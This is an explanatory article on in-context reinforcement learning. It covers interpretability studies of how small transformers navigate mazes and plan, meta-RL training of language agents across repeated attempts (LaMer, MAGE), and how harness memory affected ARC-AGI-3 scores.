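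The trained SARSA network also ran on a 3 × 3 grid with a cliff in the center cell, although it had never trained on a grid. Falling off the cliff carried a penalty of 1 and sent the agent back to the start. After 100 updates, the network's policy went around the cliff and took 4.56 steps on average to reach the goal. Textbook SARSA also took 4.56, the best possible policy 4.50 and random moves 52.84. The network therefore handled an obstacle in an unfamiliar kind of task, though on a small scale. It needed 2,000 steps of experience on nine cells because a network that copies SARSA exactly learns as slowly as SARSA. The RL² agent needed only an episode or two per maze because its weights held what mazes have in common.

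A textbook algorithm can also respond badly to a blocked route. Suppose the record holds twenty successful walks down the ten-step corridor, followed by failed pushes against a new block three steps in. Each step gives a reward of −0.04, as before. Batch SARSA counts every transition equally, so it estimates values as if the block were a door that opens at random, with probability $p$ equal to the share of forward steps from the cell before it that succeeded. The cell beyond the block is worth 0.76, so without discounting, pushing until the door opens appears to be worth 0.76 − 0.04/$p$. Turning back for the side passage is worth 0.24. Pushing looks better until $p$ falls below 1/13, which takes 240 failed pushes, or about nine attempts of thirty steps. An agent whose context held only its latest attempts would switch sooner.

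### Learning without search

Explicit search means working out the consequences of several candidate actions before acting, then comparing them to choose one. A TD update instead uses a step that has already happened to correct one estimate with another. A SARSA agent does compare actions when it chooses, but it compares stored numbers without working out where each action would lead. It can therefore learn to take the side passage without search in this strict sense.

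The distinction is less clear inside the network. Zhao and colleagues show that if each state's update is averaged over its own visits, the estimates after $\ell$ rounds of batch TD are

$$\hat v_\ell = \sum_{j=0}^{\ell-1} (\gamma \hat P)^j\, \hat r$$

where $\hat P$ is a table of how often each state followed each other state in the record, and $\hat r$ is the average reward after each state. Each round therefore takes in rewards one step further ahead. In the two-cell example, one round gives B its full value of 1, and a second gives A its 0.9. The same numbers would come from building a small model of the world out of the record and running it forward. Their own network does build this table before it starts on the updates, which lets it condense 2,000 transitions among 24 states into 2.49 kilobytes, where the 2024 construction keeps 383. But the sum follows only the policy that produced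 the record and averages over what happened under it. It does not weigh one course of action against another, so it is prediction without search.

### What the proofs establish

These results prove that a transformer's weights can encode a reinforcement learning algorithm, with about one layer per round of updates. They also show that training finds such weights in restricted settings, with small random tasks, mostly linear attention, and contexts laid out to suit the algorithm. Lin and colleagues note that their own construction establishes what a transformer could represent but does not guarantee that gradient descent would find it.

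The proofs do not show that large trained agents work this way. AdA chooses actions from camera images, and nobody gives it a list of state features or applies the discount for it. It could run something like TD, a different algorithm, or a collection of rules that fit its training tasks. Distinguishing these possibilities requires measurements inside trained networks, such as those made on maze solvers.

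Good performance can't show whether a transformer is running a reinforcement learning algorithm either, even when a theory predicts that performance. In theory, decision pretraining produces a posterior sampler, which in a bandit ignores the order of its past pulls. In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) rearranged the records of trained networks without changing the evidence. The networks' choices shifted systematically, even where their rewards closely matched those of Thompson sampling.

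## What do trained networks compute when they find their way to a goal?

In *From memories to maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) took measurements inside a small transformer that finds rewards in new mazes. They concluded that it works out partial answers, stores them with its memories of the maze, and retrieves them when choosing a move. In their account, it does not store values, as a temporal difference learner does, or simulate routes, as a planner does.

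### A small transformer in unfamiliar mazes

Fang and Rajan trained their three-layer transformer on two kinds of maze. One is a 5 × 5 grid, and the other is a seven-level tree that splits into a left and a right branch at every node, down to 64 end points.

A sensory code, which is a list of numbers, identifies each place, and the network never receives coordinates. Every new maze has new codes, so the weights can't hold anything about a particular place, and the network has to work out from its context which codes belong to neighbouring places.

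A separate policy first explores each maze and records its steps in a memory. Each entry contains a place, the action taken there, the place it led to and the reward. The network receives this memory and a query, which is the code for the agent's current place, and outputs an action. It learned to do this by decision pretraining, with the best action as the label.

Once the context contained a single reward, the network performed close to the best possible level. This is hard to explain with the constructions that run temporal difference learning, because they move information about a reward only about one step further per layer. With three layers, the network would have no value estimate for any place more than three steps from the reward. Opposite corners of the grid are eight steps apart, and the bottom of the tree is six steps from the root.

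The network also took shortcuts, routes to the reward that were not in the recorded experience. It took them in over 60% of runs, compared with 2% by chance. A table of values learned from recorded steps has no entry for an unrecorded step, and a search over recorded steps can't find one, so the network must have inferred something about how the places fit together.

Its internal activity supports this. As the record grew, the network's representations of places came to reflect the layout of the maze, and corresponding places in different mazes came to have similar representations even though their codes were unrelated. The weights supply this shared layout, while the context supplies the match between a particular maze's codes and positions in the layout.

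### Looking for stored values

A model-free agent chooses actions using stored estimates of their value. If the transformer works this way, its activity should contain these estimates. Fang and Rajan looked for them with a *probe*, a small separate model trained to predict one quantity from a network's activity.

In the tree, the probe recovered values reliably only within two or three steps of the reward. The network also chose well much further away, where it can't have been relying on values the probe could read. The values might still be present there in a form the probe can't detect, but two or three steps is also about how far three layers would carry a reward at one step per layer. The network may compute something like temporal difference values near the reward and use another method elsewhere.

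The grid is less informative here because a cell's value depends only on its distance from the reward. Any network that represents the positions of the cell and the reward therefore encodes the values implicitly, whether or not it uses them.

### Looking for a simulated route

A network that plans its route when it has to choose would draw on its memories of places along that route. To test for this, Fang and Rajan used attribution, which measures how much each memory contributed to the decision. They also blocked the network's attention to memories of places along the route to see whether its choices got worse.

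The network based its decision mainly on memories of the agent's current place and of the reward. Memories of the places in between contributed little, and the network still chose well when it couldn't attend to them. A network that simulated the route step by step should need those memories.

However, memories in a transformer also attend to one another, so a memory of the current place may have absorbed information about its neighbours in an earlier layer. If so, blocking attention from the decision to the neighbours removes nothing the decision needs. The experiment is good evidence against a simulation that starts from the agent's current place, but it doesn't exclude computation among the memories before the query is involved.

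### Heading for the goal on an inferred map

In the grid, Fang and Rajan infer that the network places both the current cell and the reward on its internal map and heads in the direction of the reward. An idealized version of this rule is

$$a^\star = \arg\max_a \; u_a \cdot (g - x)$$

where $x$ is the agent's position, $g$ is the reward's position, and $u_a$ is the direction in which action $a$ moves the agent. If the reward lies three cells east and one cell north, the angle to it is about 18 degrees from due east, and the rule picks east. The calculation needs two positions and nothing about the cells between them, which explains both the blocking result and the shortcuts.

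The rule uses no stored values and no search, and it works because no obstacle lies between the agent and the goal. In the blocked corridor, the angle to the goal points straight into the block. An agent with only this rule would push against the block until time ran out and score −1.2, the same as the agent whose fixed skill includes no detour.

People and networks need a second source of information to navigate around obstacles. Lan, Hunt and Summerfield (2025), in *Goal-directed navigation in humans and deep reinforcement learning agents*, had 401 people find their way through unfamiliar 8 × 8 grids in three experiments. At each step, participants could usually pick either a direction or one of the neighbouring objects. Their choices showed whether they were thinking about headings or about which places connect. They picked directions on 73.8% of steps in open grids and on 63.6% in grids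 with obstacles. When participants could pick only directions, they took more steps to reach the goal, especially in grids with obstacles.

Lan and colleagues also trained networks by reinforcement learning on an equivalent task, with a new grid every time. These networks mixed the two strategies in nearly the same way as people and developed separate units for each. A network can therefore learn to combine heading with knowledge of connections when its training includes obstacles. The angle rule in Fang and Rajan's network probably comes from its training mazes and is not a general property of transformers.

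Training also affects whether a network builds a usable map. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained copies of GPT-2, a small twelve-layer language model, on 4 × 4 grids with randomly named cells. One copy learned to predict the next step of random walks. Others learned to output the shortest path between two cells after reading a walk through the grid.

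The random-walk copy built a coordinate system. To find the layer at which the network no longer needed the directions travelled, Baumgartner and colleagues erased them from its activity at one layer after another and tested it on completing loops of four to twelve steps. Erasing them in the early layers reduced its accuracy to almost nothing. From the eighth layer on, it made no difference, so by then the network had turned the directions into positions. This copy also predicted 98.3% of next steps correctly on 5 × 5 grids, which it had never seen.

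The shortest-path copies depended on the list of directions through all twelve layers. One scored 100% on the kind of problem it had trained on but 3.6% on paths from edge to edge of a 5 × 5 grid. Another had a second round of training with random walks as context. Like Fang and Rajan's network, it then had to read a record of exploration and give the best move. It generalized better but still had no self-sufficient map, perhaps because it kept the method it learned in the first round. Whatever the reason, training on best actions doesn't guarantee a map.

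### Marking the path through the tree

Angles are no use in the tree, because two end points can be close together on a drawing and twelve steps apart for an agent that has to climb to the root and down again. The best moves follow a simple pattern, though. With the reward at an end point, the 127 places divide as follows:

| Where the agent stands | Number of places | Best move |
|---|---|---|
| On the path from the root to the reward | 6 | Left or right, depending on the reward |
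| At the reward | 1 | None |
| Anywhere else | 120 | Back up to the parent |

An agent that always moves up to the parent is right in 120 of the 126 places where it has to move (95%), but it never reaches the reward because it climbs to the root and gets stuck. The task is difficult only in the other six places, which are on the path from the root to the reward.

Fang and Rajan infer that the network handles exactly these places separately. Memories on the path from the root to the reward get a tag in the network's activity, and everywhere else the network goes to the parent by default. To choose a move, it only has to check whether its current place has a tag.

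Suppose the path from the root to the reward is left, right, right, left, right, left. The root and the next five places on that path have tags. An agent at the far left end point, six left turns from the root, finds no tag and keeps moving up until it finds one. After five moves it reaches the root's left child, which has a tag for "right". It then follows the tags right, right, left, right, left to the reward. This takes ten steps in total, the fewest possible, and the agent doesn't compare routes or estimate how much reward lies ahead.

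The tags differ in every maze because they depend on where the reward is and on which code leads to which. The weights hold the procedure for assigning tags and the rule for using them, not the tags themselves.

The memories never receive the query, so this computation can't depend on the agent's location. One set of tags works for every starting place in the maze, while a planner that searches from its current place has to search again for each one. Fang and Rajan describe the network's memory as storing both raw experience and cached computations, which are results worked out in advance and kept for later use.

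### Planning done in advance

The tree poses an obvious problem for the claim that this is neither model-free nor model-based. To tag the path, the network has to find the memory of the step that led to the reward, then the memory of the step that led to that place, and so on back to the root. Linking known steps backwards from a goal is a standard way to plan, so one could say that the network plans in the usual way but does so early and stores the result.

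Other work on small transformers describes very similar mechanisms in the same terms. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a six-layer network to output the path from the root of a 16-node tree to a given goal. The network was correct on 99.7% of 15,000 unseen trees. They found that it starts at the goal and climbs one level of the tree per layer, which they call backward chaining.

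For longer paths, the network also climbs from other places in the tree at the same time and stores these partial paths in spare positions of its input. It then merges them with the path from the goal. When Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the stored partial paths with those from a different tree, the network's output changed substantially for paths of more than five steps but not for paths of up to four, so the network was using the stored results for longer paths. Where neither method reached far enough, the network used a rule of thumb, favoring branches that didn't end immediately, much as Fang and Rajan's network defaults to the parent.

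In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) found a version of this in more general graphs, where a place can have several routes leading into it. Their network stores the set of places reachable from each place, and each layer extends these sets by merging them. For example, if 3 is reachable from 1, and 5 is reachable from 3, then 5 is reachable from 1. They call this search, although the network does it for every place at once. Merging can double the reach with each layer, to two, four and then eight steps, so in principle three layers are enough to cover the six steps of Fang and Rajan's tree.

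How fast the look-ahead grows with the number of layers depends on the setup. Ma and Sojoudi (*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, 2026) proved that a transformer with $k \geq 3$ layers can search $1 + 2^{k-3}$ steps ahead, which is two steps with three layers and nine with six. This count isn't directly comparable with Fang and Rajan's, because Ma and Sojoudi's early layers have to assemble each connection from separate items of input, whereas each of Fang and Rajan's memories arrives as a complete step. In both cases the look-ahead is held in the memories, where later layers can read it.

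There are also good reasons not to call this "planning". The tags don't encode how good a place is or what would happen after each available action. The network makes no comparisons when it chooses an action, so it does no explicit search at that point.

The network may not search earlier either. Only one route connects any two places in a tree, so linking backwards from the reward produces a single chain with no alternatives to compare. Ma and Sojoudi also argue that trees in general hardly require search, which they say involves choosing among branches, remembering what has been explored and backing out of dead ends. A network that can link backwards through a tree could fail in a maze with loops, where it would have to pick the shorter of two routes.

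The disagreement is partly about what "model-based" means. The record of steps is a model of what each action leads to, and the network uses it to produce the tags before the query comes in. In that sense the method is model-based. When the network chooses an action, it reads something closer to a stored instruction, such as "go right here", which is neither a value nor a prediction.

Researchers have long counted work done before a decision as planning. The Dyna agents in the blocking maze use their model to improve stored values between moves and then act on those values. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) also uses the term for both the use of a model during training and its use at decision time. By that standard, "planning in advance" fairly describes what happens in the tree. This is compatible with the abstract of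 *From memories to maps*, which claims only that the strategies are not *standard* model-free or model-based planning. "Planning in advance" doesn't fit the grid, because subtracting one position from another involves no chain of steps, either before or during the decision.

The distinction matters when a route closes. An agent that reads stored tags will follow the old path to the block, because the network computed the tags before the route closed. It recovers only if the failed step enters the record and the network then assigns different tags. An agent that checks its route as it chooses each action can change course as soon as it detects the block. *From memories to maps* doesn't show which would happen, because its mazes don't change after the exploring policy has recorded them.

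### Planning at the moment of choice

Networks that do plan when they choose an action work differently inside. The clearest example is an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 × 8 grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent learned by ordinary model-free reinforcement learning, without being given a model of the game.

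Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result. Using probes, they found that the agent represents, for each square, whether it will step there later and which way it will push a box from there. Together, these predictions trace a route. The agent extends several routes at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some examples it starts on an obvious route that it can't complete, then switches to a longer one. In others it revises its plan when a wall appears or disappears.

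The agent's plans also improve when it has more time to compute. When Bush and colleagues made it stand still for five steps before its first move, the plan they decoded from its activity more closely matched what it then did. A network that only looked up stored instructions would not benefit from the delay.

To test whether the agent acts on its plans, they built puzzles with a short and a long route and altered activity in the last of its three layers so that the agent represented the short route as one it would never take. The agent then solved the puzzle by walking the long route in 98.8% of cases. When the choice was between two routes for a box, the alteration succeeded in 80.6% of cases. Random alterations of the same size succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases, respectively.

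In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the weights of the same kind of network. They found that parts of its activity mark the squares along a planned path, and that the weights extend the path one square at a time. When the path runs into a wall, a negative signal appears there and travels back along the path, erasing the last few steps so that another route can grow in their place. This form of backtracking takes place before the agent has moved.

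Even this agent stores much of what it works out, keeping its plan from one move to the next. When Taufeeque and colleagues wiped the stored paths at each step, so that the agent had to rebuild them from the current view, the share of puzzles it solved fell by 57.6%. Wiping the parts that hold no paths lowered it by 10.5%. The Sokoban agent differs from the maze transformer, which also stores results, in that it keeps revising its stored plan in light of what lies ahead and can drop a route before that route fails.

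The Sokoban agent plans but doesn't adapt in context, since it sees the whole board from the start and doesn't need to learn from rewards during a puzzle. The examples of networks that both adapt in context and plan when choosing an action come from neuroscience, where researchers gave the models a way to simulate.

*A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* (Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar, 2024) trains a network across many tasks, as in RL², and lets it either move or spend time imagining a series of moves drawn from its own policy. The network learned to imagine when doing so was worth the time. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) compares this design to Dyna, except that imagined experience changes the network's activity, not its weights.

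*Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* (Chen, Callaway and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to a network that also chooses which computations to perform. The network can take mental actions as well as physical ones. Mental actions slightly reduce its reward and return a piece of information, such as the outcome of a possible move. The researchers froze the weights after training. On a planning task, the network then took mental actions in a sequence resembling best-first search, a textbook method that always explores the most promising option next. On a simpler choice task, the running estimates that an ideal reasoner would keep could be read almost perfectly from the network's activity.

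These networks show that training across tasks can produce real search at the moment of choice in a network with fixed weights. However, they had a separate module that predicts the future and extra time to query it. Fang and Rajan's maze transformer had neither, and it had only three layers and one pass in which to choose, so preparing answers in advance may have been the only method that could work.

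### How far the findings reach

The maze study covers one small architecture on tasks with 25 and 127 places. Fang and Rajan also examined a six-layer version, which is still far smaller than AdA. The strategies depend closely on the mazes, so a different maze would probably have produced different ones. Heading by angle works in an open grid and tagging a single path works in a tree, but neither would be enough in a building with corridors, loops and doors that close.

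The training signal matters as much. Liang and Lai's networks learned to compute SARSA, a model-free method, because they were trained to copy its updates. Fang and Rajan's network was trained on the best action in each place, which doesn't specify a method for finding that action. So far the evidence is against a single algorithm behind all in-context reinforcement learning, so the two results need not conflict.

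Finding a map or a tag also doesn't establish that the network navigates by it. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) re-examines a transformer trained on New York taxi rides, which earlier researchers had judged very far from recovering the true street map because its routes broke down. It argues that a network can have a faithful map and still navigate unreliably, because the mechanisms that locate it on the map can fail on their own. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) found a coarse map of the grid in a language model agent's activity, including the approximate positions of agent and goal, but this map became markedly less accurate after the model had reasoned about its move. Fang and Rajan's blocking experiment gives them better grounds than a probe alone, since it tests which memories the decision needs, but the tags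 and the angle rule remain inferences about how the network uses those memories.

The study's largest gap is exploration. Another policy had already recorded the maze before the transformer made a choice, so the study describes how a network uses a finished record to choose a good action, but not how an agent collects a useful record. The agent in the blocked corridor has to do both, and its first failure determines what it can learn from.

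Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, study this case, in which the network's actions determine what enters its context next. They showed by construction that transformers can approximate bandit, active learning and online reinforcement learning algorithms over a limited number of steps. They also showed that small transformers can learn to execute three such procedures by copying them. When they trained networks on rewards instead of correct actions, different rewards produced different ways of choosing. An agent that has to find its own evidence may therefore cache, for example, a list of places it has yet to try rather than a path to a known reward.

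## Do language-model agents adapt in this way?

In 2024, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues found in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* that language models often failed to explore even simple bandit problems without substantial help. The best models now learn much harder tasks. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra played puzzle games with unstated rules and used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

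Language models do adapt, but they also reason in words, so it is hard to tell how much of their success comes from trial and error. Suppose an agent runs into the block in the corridor and writes: "The corridor is closed three steps in. Buildings usually have another way through, so try the side passage." The first sentence records what the agent learned from the attempt. The claim about buildings comes from the weights, and choosing the side passage involves a small amount of planning. If the agent turns back at once, it gets the same returns as the planner with an outdated map.

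### Training a model across three attempts

*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea behind RL² to Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion weights. The method, LaMer, gives the model up to three attempts at a task, each from the same starting state, and stops after a success. After a failure, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong and what to do next, then tries again with its earlier attempts and reflections in its context.

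In training, each action gets credit for the reward that follows in its own attempt and for part of the reward in later attempts:

$$G_t^{(n)} = g_t^{(n)} + \sum_{m=n+1}^{N-1} \gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,m-n}\, g_0^{(m)}$$

Here $g_t^{(n)}$ is the return from step $t$ to the end of attempt $n$, $g_0^{(m)}$ is the return of a whole later attempt $m$, $N$ is the number of attempts, and $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ is a discount between attempts, normally 0.6. If the reward for success is 1, the first attempt gets credit of 1 if it succeeds, 0.6 if only the second does, and 0.36 if only the third does.

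This can favor a strategy that succeeds less often on the first attempt. Suppose one strategy succeeds half the time but repeats the same failure on every retry, so it is worth 0.5. Another succeeds on only 30% of first attempts, but its failures always reveal the solution, so it is worth 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72. Ordinary training counts one attempt at a time and would favor the first strategy. Reflections also receive reward from the next attempt, so the model learns to write notes that help.

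Jiang and colleagues compared LaMer with four ordinary reinforcement learning methods, which trained on the same number of attempts but treated each attempt separately. They used Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle; MineSweeper, in which the player clears a board of hidden mines; and WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent must find a requested product. The table shows the best ordinary method.

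| Task | Training | Solved on attempt one | Within two | Within three | Share of first failures solved on attempt two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Ordinary | 41.6% | 43.6% | 44.1% | 3% |
| Sokoban | LaMer | 42.4% | 52.0% | 55.9% | 17% |
| MineSweeper | Ordinary | 52.0% | 54.9% | 55.1% | 6% |
| MineSweeper | LaMer | 44.1% | 66.4% | 74.4% | 40% |
| WebShop | Ordinary | 73.4% | 74.6% | 75.2% | 5% |
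| WebShop | LaMer | 67.8% | 84.4% | 89.1% | 52% |

The last column follows from the others. In MineSweeper, for example, LaMer failed on 55.9% of the boards on its first attempt. On its second, it solved another 22.3% of all boards, or 40% of those it had failed.

The ordinary agent gains almost nothing from a second attempt. LaMer gains a lot, but that alone doesn't show that it learned from the first. Even an agent without memory solves more tasks with more attempts if it varies its play. Such an agent, if it averaged 44.1% on a single MineSweeper attempt, would solve between 44.1% and 82.5% of boards within three attempts, depending on how much the boards differ in difficulty. LaMer's 74.4% is within that range. Jiang and colleagues also found that LaMer's play was more varied than the ordinary agent's, so variety probably accounts for some of the gain.

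The differences between tasks suggest that it doesn't account for everything. In Sokoban the whole puzzle is visible from the start, so a failed attempt shows only that the plan was bad. MineSweeper and WebShop hide information that an attempt can uncover, such as the position of a mine, and LaMer recovered from far more of its failures on those tasks. LaMer also did worse than the ordinary agent on its first attempt at both, as expected of an agent that gives up some early reward for information. AdA showed no such sacrifice. But LaMer's lower start could also mean that training across attempts taught the model less about succeeding on the first try.

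### Harder puzzles and unfamiliar chores

When Jiang and colleagues added boxes to Sokoban and mines to MineSweeper, both kinds of agent did worse. LaMer still led by about 10 percentage points on the hardest Sokoban puzzles and 5 on the hardest MineSweeper boards.

They then used ALFWorld, a simulated household in which the agent reads descriptions and types commands. They trained the agent on four kinds of chore: putting an object somewhere, examining it under a lamp, cleaning it and heating it. Two other kinds, cooling an object and putting away two objects, appeared only in the test.

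| Chore | Prompting only | Ordinary training | LaMer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examine (trained) | 52.9% | 83.0% | 100.0% |
| Clean (trained) | 48.4% | 67.9% | 90.2% |
| Heat (trained) | 44.8% | 86.6% | 89.5% |
| Cool (new) | 42.8% | 58.1% | 81.0% |
| Put away two objects (new) | 21.2% | 36.0% | 50.2% |

LaMer leads by 23 and 14 points on the new chores, about as much as on examining and cleaning, so the benefit carries over. But the changes are mild, since cooling an object takes much the same steps as heating one, with a different appliance. AdA failed on tasks that needed a kind of action it had hardly ever used in training, and ALFWorld doesn't test that.

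### Reflections, raw records and scores

LaMer's context normally contains both the record of earlier attempts and the reflections on them. Jiang and colleagues also trained versions that kept only one.

| What the context kept | Sokoban | MineSweeper | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records only | 34.8% | 69.5% | 89.3% |
| Reflections only | 56.4% | 80.5% | 92.8% |
| Both | 55.9% | 74.4% | 89.1% |

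Reflections alone beat raw records alone on every task, and adding the records to the reflections slightly lowered performance. Jiang and colleagues suspect that reflections give the model shorter and more focused guidance. The result is good evidence that LaMer's gains don't come only from variety, because if they did, the content of the context would matter much less. The evidence isn't conclusive, since each version was trained separately.

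The records contain all the evidence, whereas a reflection contains the model's conclusions from them and a plan for the next attempt. The model therefore does part of its reasoning between attempts and stores the result in words, much as Fang and Rajan's network worked out tags for its memories before it had to choose a move. On Sokoban, where there is nothing hidden to discover, the agent with only raw records scored 34.8%, below the best ordinary agent's 44.1%. The written reflections helped there, so "learning from experience" does not describe the whole gain.

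LaMer also had less room to plan during an attempt than most current models. To speed up training, its developers switched off the long private reasoning that Qwen3-4B can produce before each action. They kept the written reflections between attempts, so most of the explicit thinking about past failures had to happen there.

LaMer's ablation varies the form of the feedback but not whether it is true. Kwon and colleagues' models improved about as much with false scores as with true ones, but they had no special training in using feedback. LaMer's training rewards using feedback well, so its agent may respond to success and failure more than their models did. The ablation can't show this, because an agent that always wrote "try something different" would also pass it, at least in part.

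### Rewarding the last attempt

LaMer pays for success on any attempt. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MAGE*, argue that a learner should be judged on how well it does at the end, and reward each attempt for its improvement over the one before. Over a whole lifetime, the intermediate results cancel out:

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} \big[R(\tau_n) - R(\tau_{n-1})\big] = R(\tau_N), \qquad R(\tau_0) = 0$$

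where $R(\tau_n)$ is the reward from attempt $n$. An agent that fails twice and then succeeds earns 0 + 0 + 1 = 1. An agent that succeeds and then fails twice earns 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. (Training also discounts later attempts by 0.6, so in practice early attempts keep some weight.)

Yang and colleagues trained the same model, Qwen3-4B, on lifetimes of three attempts, this time with private reasoning switched on. In WebShop, it solved 66.4% of tasks on the first attempt and 100% within five, two more attempts than it had in training. In Sokoban, it rose from 40.6% to 77.3%. These figures again count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, so repeated attempts alone could explain nearly all of the WebShop gain. An agent with no memory and a 66.4% chance on every task would solve 99.6% within five attempts. Better evidence of learning is that the best ordinary method reached only 79.7% in WebShop,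 though that comparison again mixes learning with variety.

MAGE's games against opponents are a cleaner case of adaptation. In each lifetime, the agent plays one opponent whose fixed strategy it isn't told, so it has to infer the strategy from earlier games. In tic-tac-toe against a tree-search program, MAGE succeeded in 67.2% of cases, LaMer in 60.2% and the best ordinary method in 41.4%. The results from Kuhn poker, a simplified card game, are much less informative. MAGE reached the highest possible success rate, 65.6%, but so did an ordinary method, and the model without any training scored 64.8%.

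Jiang and colleagues, who developed LaMer, found that it had a clear lead on WebShop and Sokoban, but Yang and colleagues found that it trailed the best ordinary method on both. In the latter comparison, LaMer solved 70.3% of WebShop tasks against 79.7%, and scored 68.8% against 71.9% in Sokoban. The two groups used different settings, and the difference in private reasoning could matter. An ordinary agent that can think at length before each move may be able to work out a different approach after a failure without special training, which would leave less for LaMer to add. These comparisons don't settle whether that is the reason, because other differences between the set-ups may also have mattered.

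### Games with unstated rules

ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that the AI benchmarking foundation ARC Prize launched in March 2026, tests adaptation on a larger scale. At each step, the agent receives a 64 × 64 grid of colored cells and a list of legal actions. It has to play to find out what the cells stand for, what the actions do and how to win. Each game has several levels, and what an agent learns on one can help on the next, so a whole game works like a lifetime.

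The score compares the number of actions an agent needs on each level with the number that people needed when they first saw the game. An agent scores 100% if it completes every level of every game at least as efficiently as this human baseline. People can solve all the games, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score only 48% on the public games.

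Because the rules are unstated, an agent can hardly reach a high score without learning from its own actions. Each action returns only the new grid and the current level, so the only sign of success is reaching the next level. With so little reward, the agent has to learn mostly from how the grid changes, as the walking robots learned from their own movements.

A fixed skill could still explain some of the success. ARC Prize (2026) keeps a set of test games hidden so that nobody can memorize their solutions, but a model may have been trained on similar games. It could then recognize a familiar type of puzzle after a few moves and have little left to learn.

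### What the harness keeps

Astra scored 62.7% in September with one harness and 99.9% with another, using the same weights. A harness is the software around a language model that controls what information the model retains and which tools it can use.

The dispute over harnesses had begun in July, when OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the hidden games. OpenAI found two causes in the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see only its past moves and brief notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with *compaction*, which summarizes old history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

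By September, ARC Prize was reporting scores for two harnesses. Its Standard harness carries forward the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next, in a form that outsiders can't read, and uses compaction for long histories. ARC Prize ran Astra with both at several levels of reasoning effort, which sets how much the model thinks before it acts:

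| Reasoning effort | Standard: score and cost | Provider Adapter: score and cost |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

The two headline scores come from different levels of effort. At maximum effort, the fair comparison is 62.7% against 98.6%.

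Astra did much better with longer thinking when it had only its notes, but extra effort made almost no difference when it kept its earlier reasoning. This suggests that thinking can partly replace memory, because a model that has lost its earlier conclusions can work some of them out again. Conversely, OpenAI found that Sol thought for less time before each action once it could see its past reasoning. Thinking can also replace trials. With the Standard harness, maximum effort cost about half as much as medium effort because Astra finished the games in fewer actions.

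The title of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, is a stronger conclusion than these results support. Sol had the same two kinds of help in OpenAI's experiment but scored only 38.3%. Astra's score depended on both the memory and Astra's ability to use it better than Sol did.

ARC Prize left out provider-specific settings to compare models fairly, The Decoder reported in July. That is sensible for ranking models. But an agent that learns in context stores what it learns only in that context, so a harness that discards part of the context also discards part of the learning. A test of whether these models adapt should therefore evaluate the model together with its memory.

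Even so, the gap between the two harnesses reflects planning as well as adaptation. Private reasoning can contain facts about the game, such as "the blue cell opens the door", along with plans for the next ten moves and routes the model has already rejected. A model that loses this reasoning has to relearn those facts and redo its planning. Since outsiders can't read the reasoning, they can't tell which loss hurts performance more.

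### Building a model of the game

The parts of Astra's approach that ARC Prize could see look a lot like planning. Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state of a game and planning its actions. In terms of the corridor example, it explored to draw a map, then used the map to choose its route.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, built this approach into a harness called Schema. The language model writes the rules of each game as a program, checks the program's predictions against what has happened so far, and revises it when they are wrong. It then plans inside the program. This makes it possible to compare the same model on the same public games in three arrangements:

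| Harness for GPT-5.6 Sol | What it adds | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Official harness in July | Past moves and brief notes | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's harness | Retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
| Schema | A tested program of the rules, and planning inside it | 95.35% |

Better memory added 25 points, and Schema scored another 57 points higher. Some of that second gain comes from the scoring, because Zeng and colleagues reran every game that scored below 80 with more reasoning effort and kept the better result. But reruns can't easily explain a difference this large, and the weights never changed, so much of what Sol lacked was an organized way to turn its experience into a model and search it.

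Schema clearly uses explicit search, since the program lets the agent compare sequences of actions before taking them. It also clearly adapts, because the program starts out wrong and improves only through the agent's experience. The score depends on both, because the agent learns the rules it plans with through trial and error, which without the program would leave it with just a long list of moves.

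Stronger reasoning also raised scores before Astra. Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, reached 30.2% in July, and ARC Prize credited its logical reasoning, according to The Decoder. Opus 5 translated some games into algebra and worked out equations for reflections by itself. Its score is hard to compare with Sol's 7.8% because the two models may not have had the same memory features in the test. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* presents the benchmark as a combined test of novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation, so a higher score can come from improving at any of these.

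### The results of December 2026

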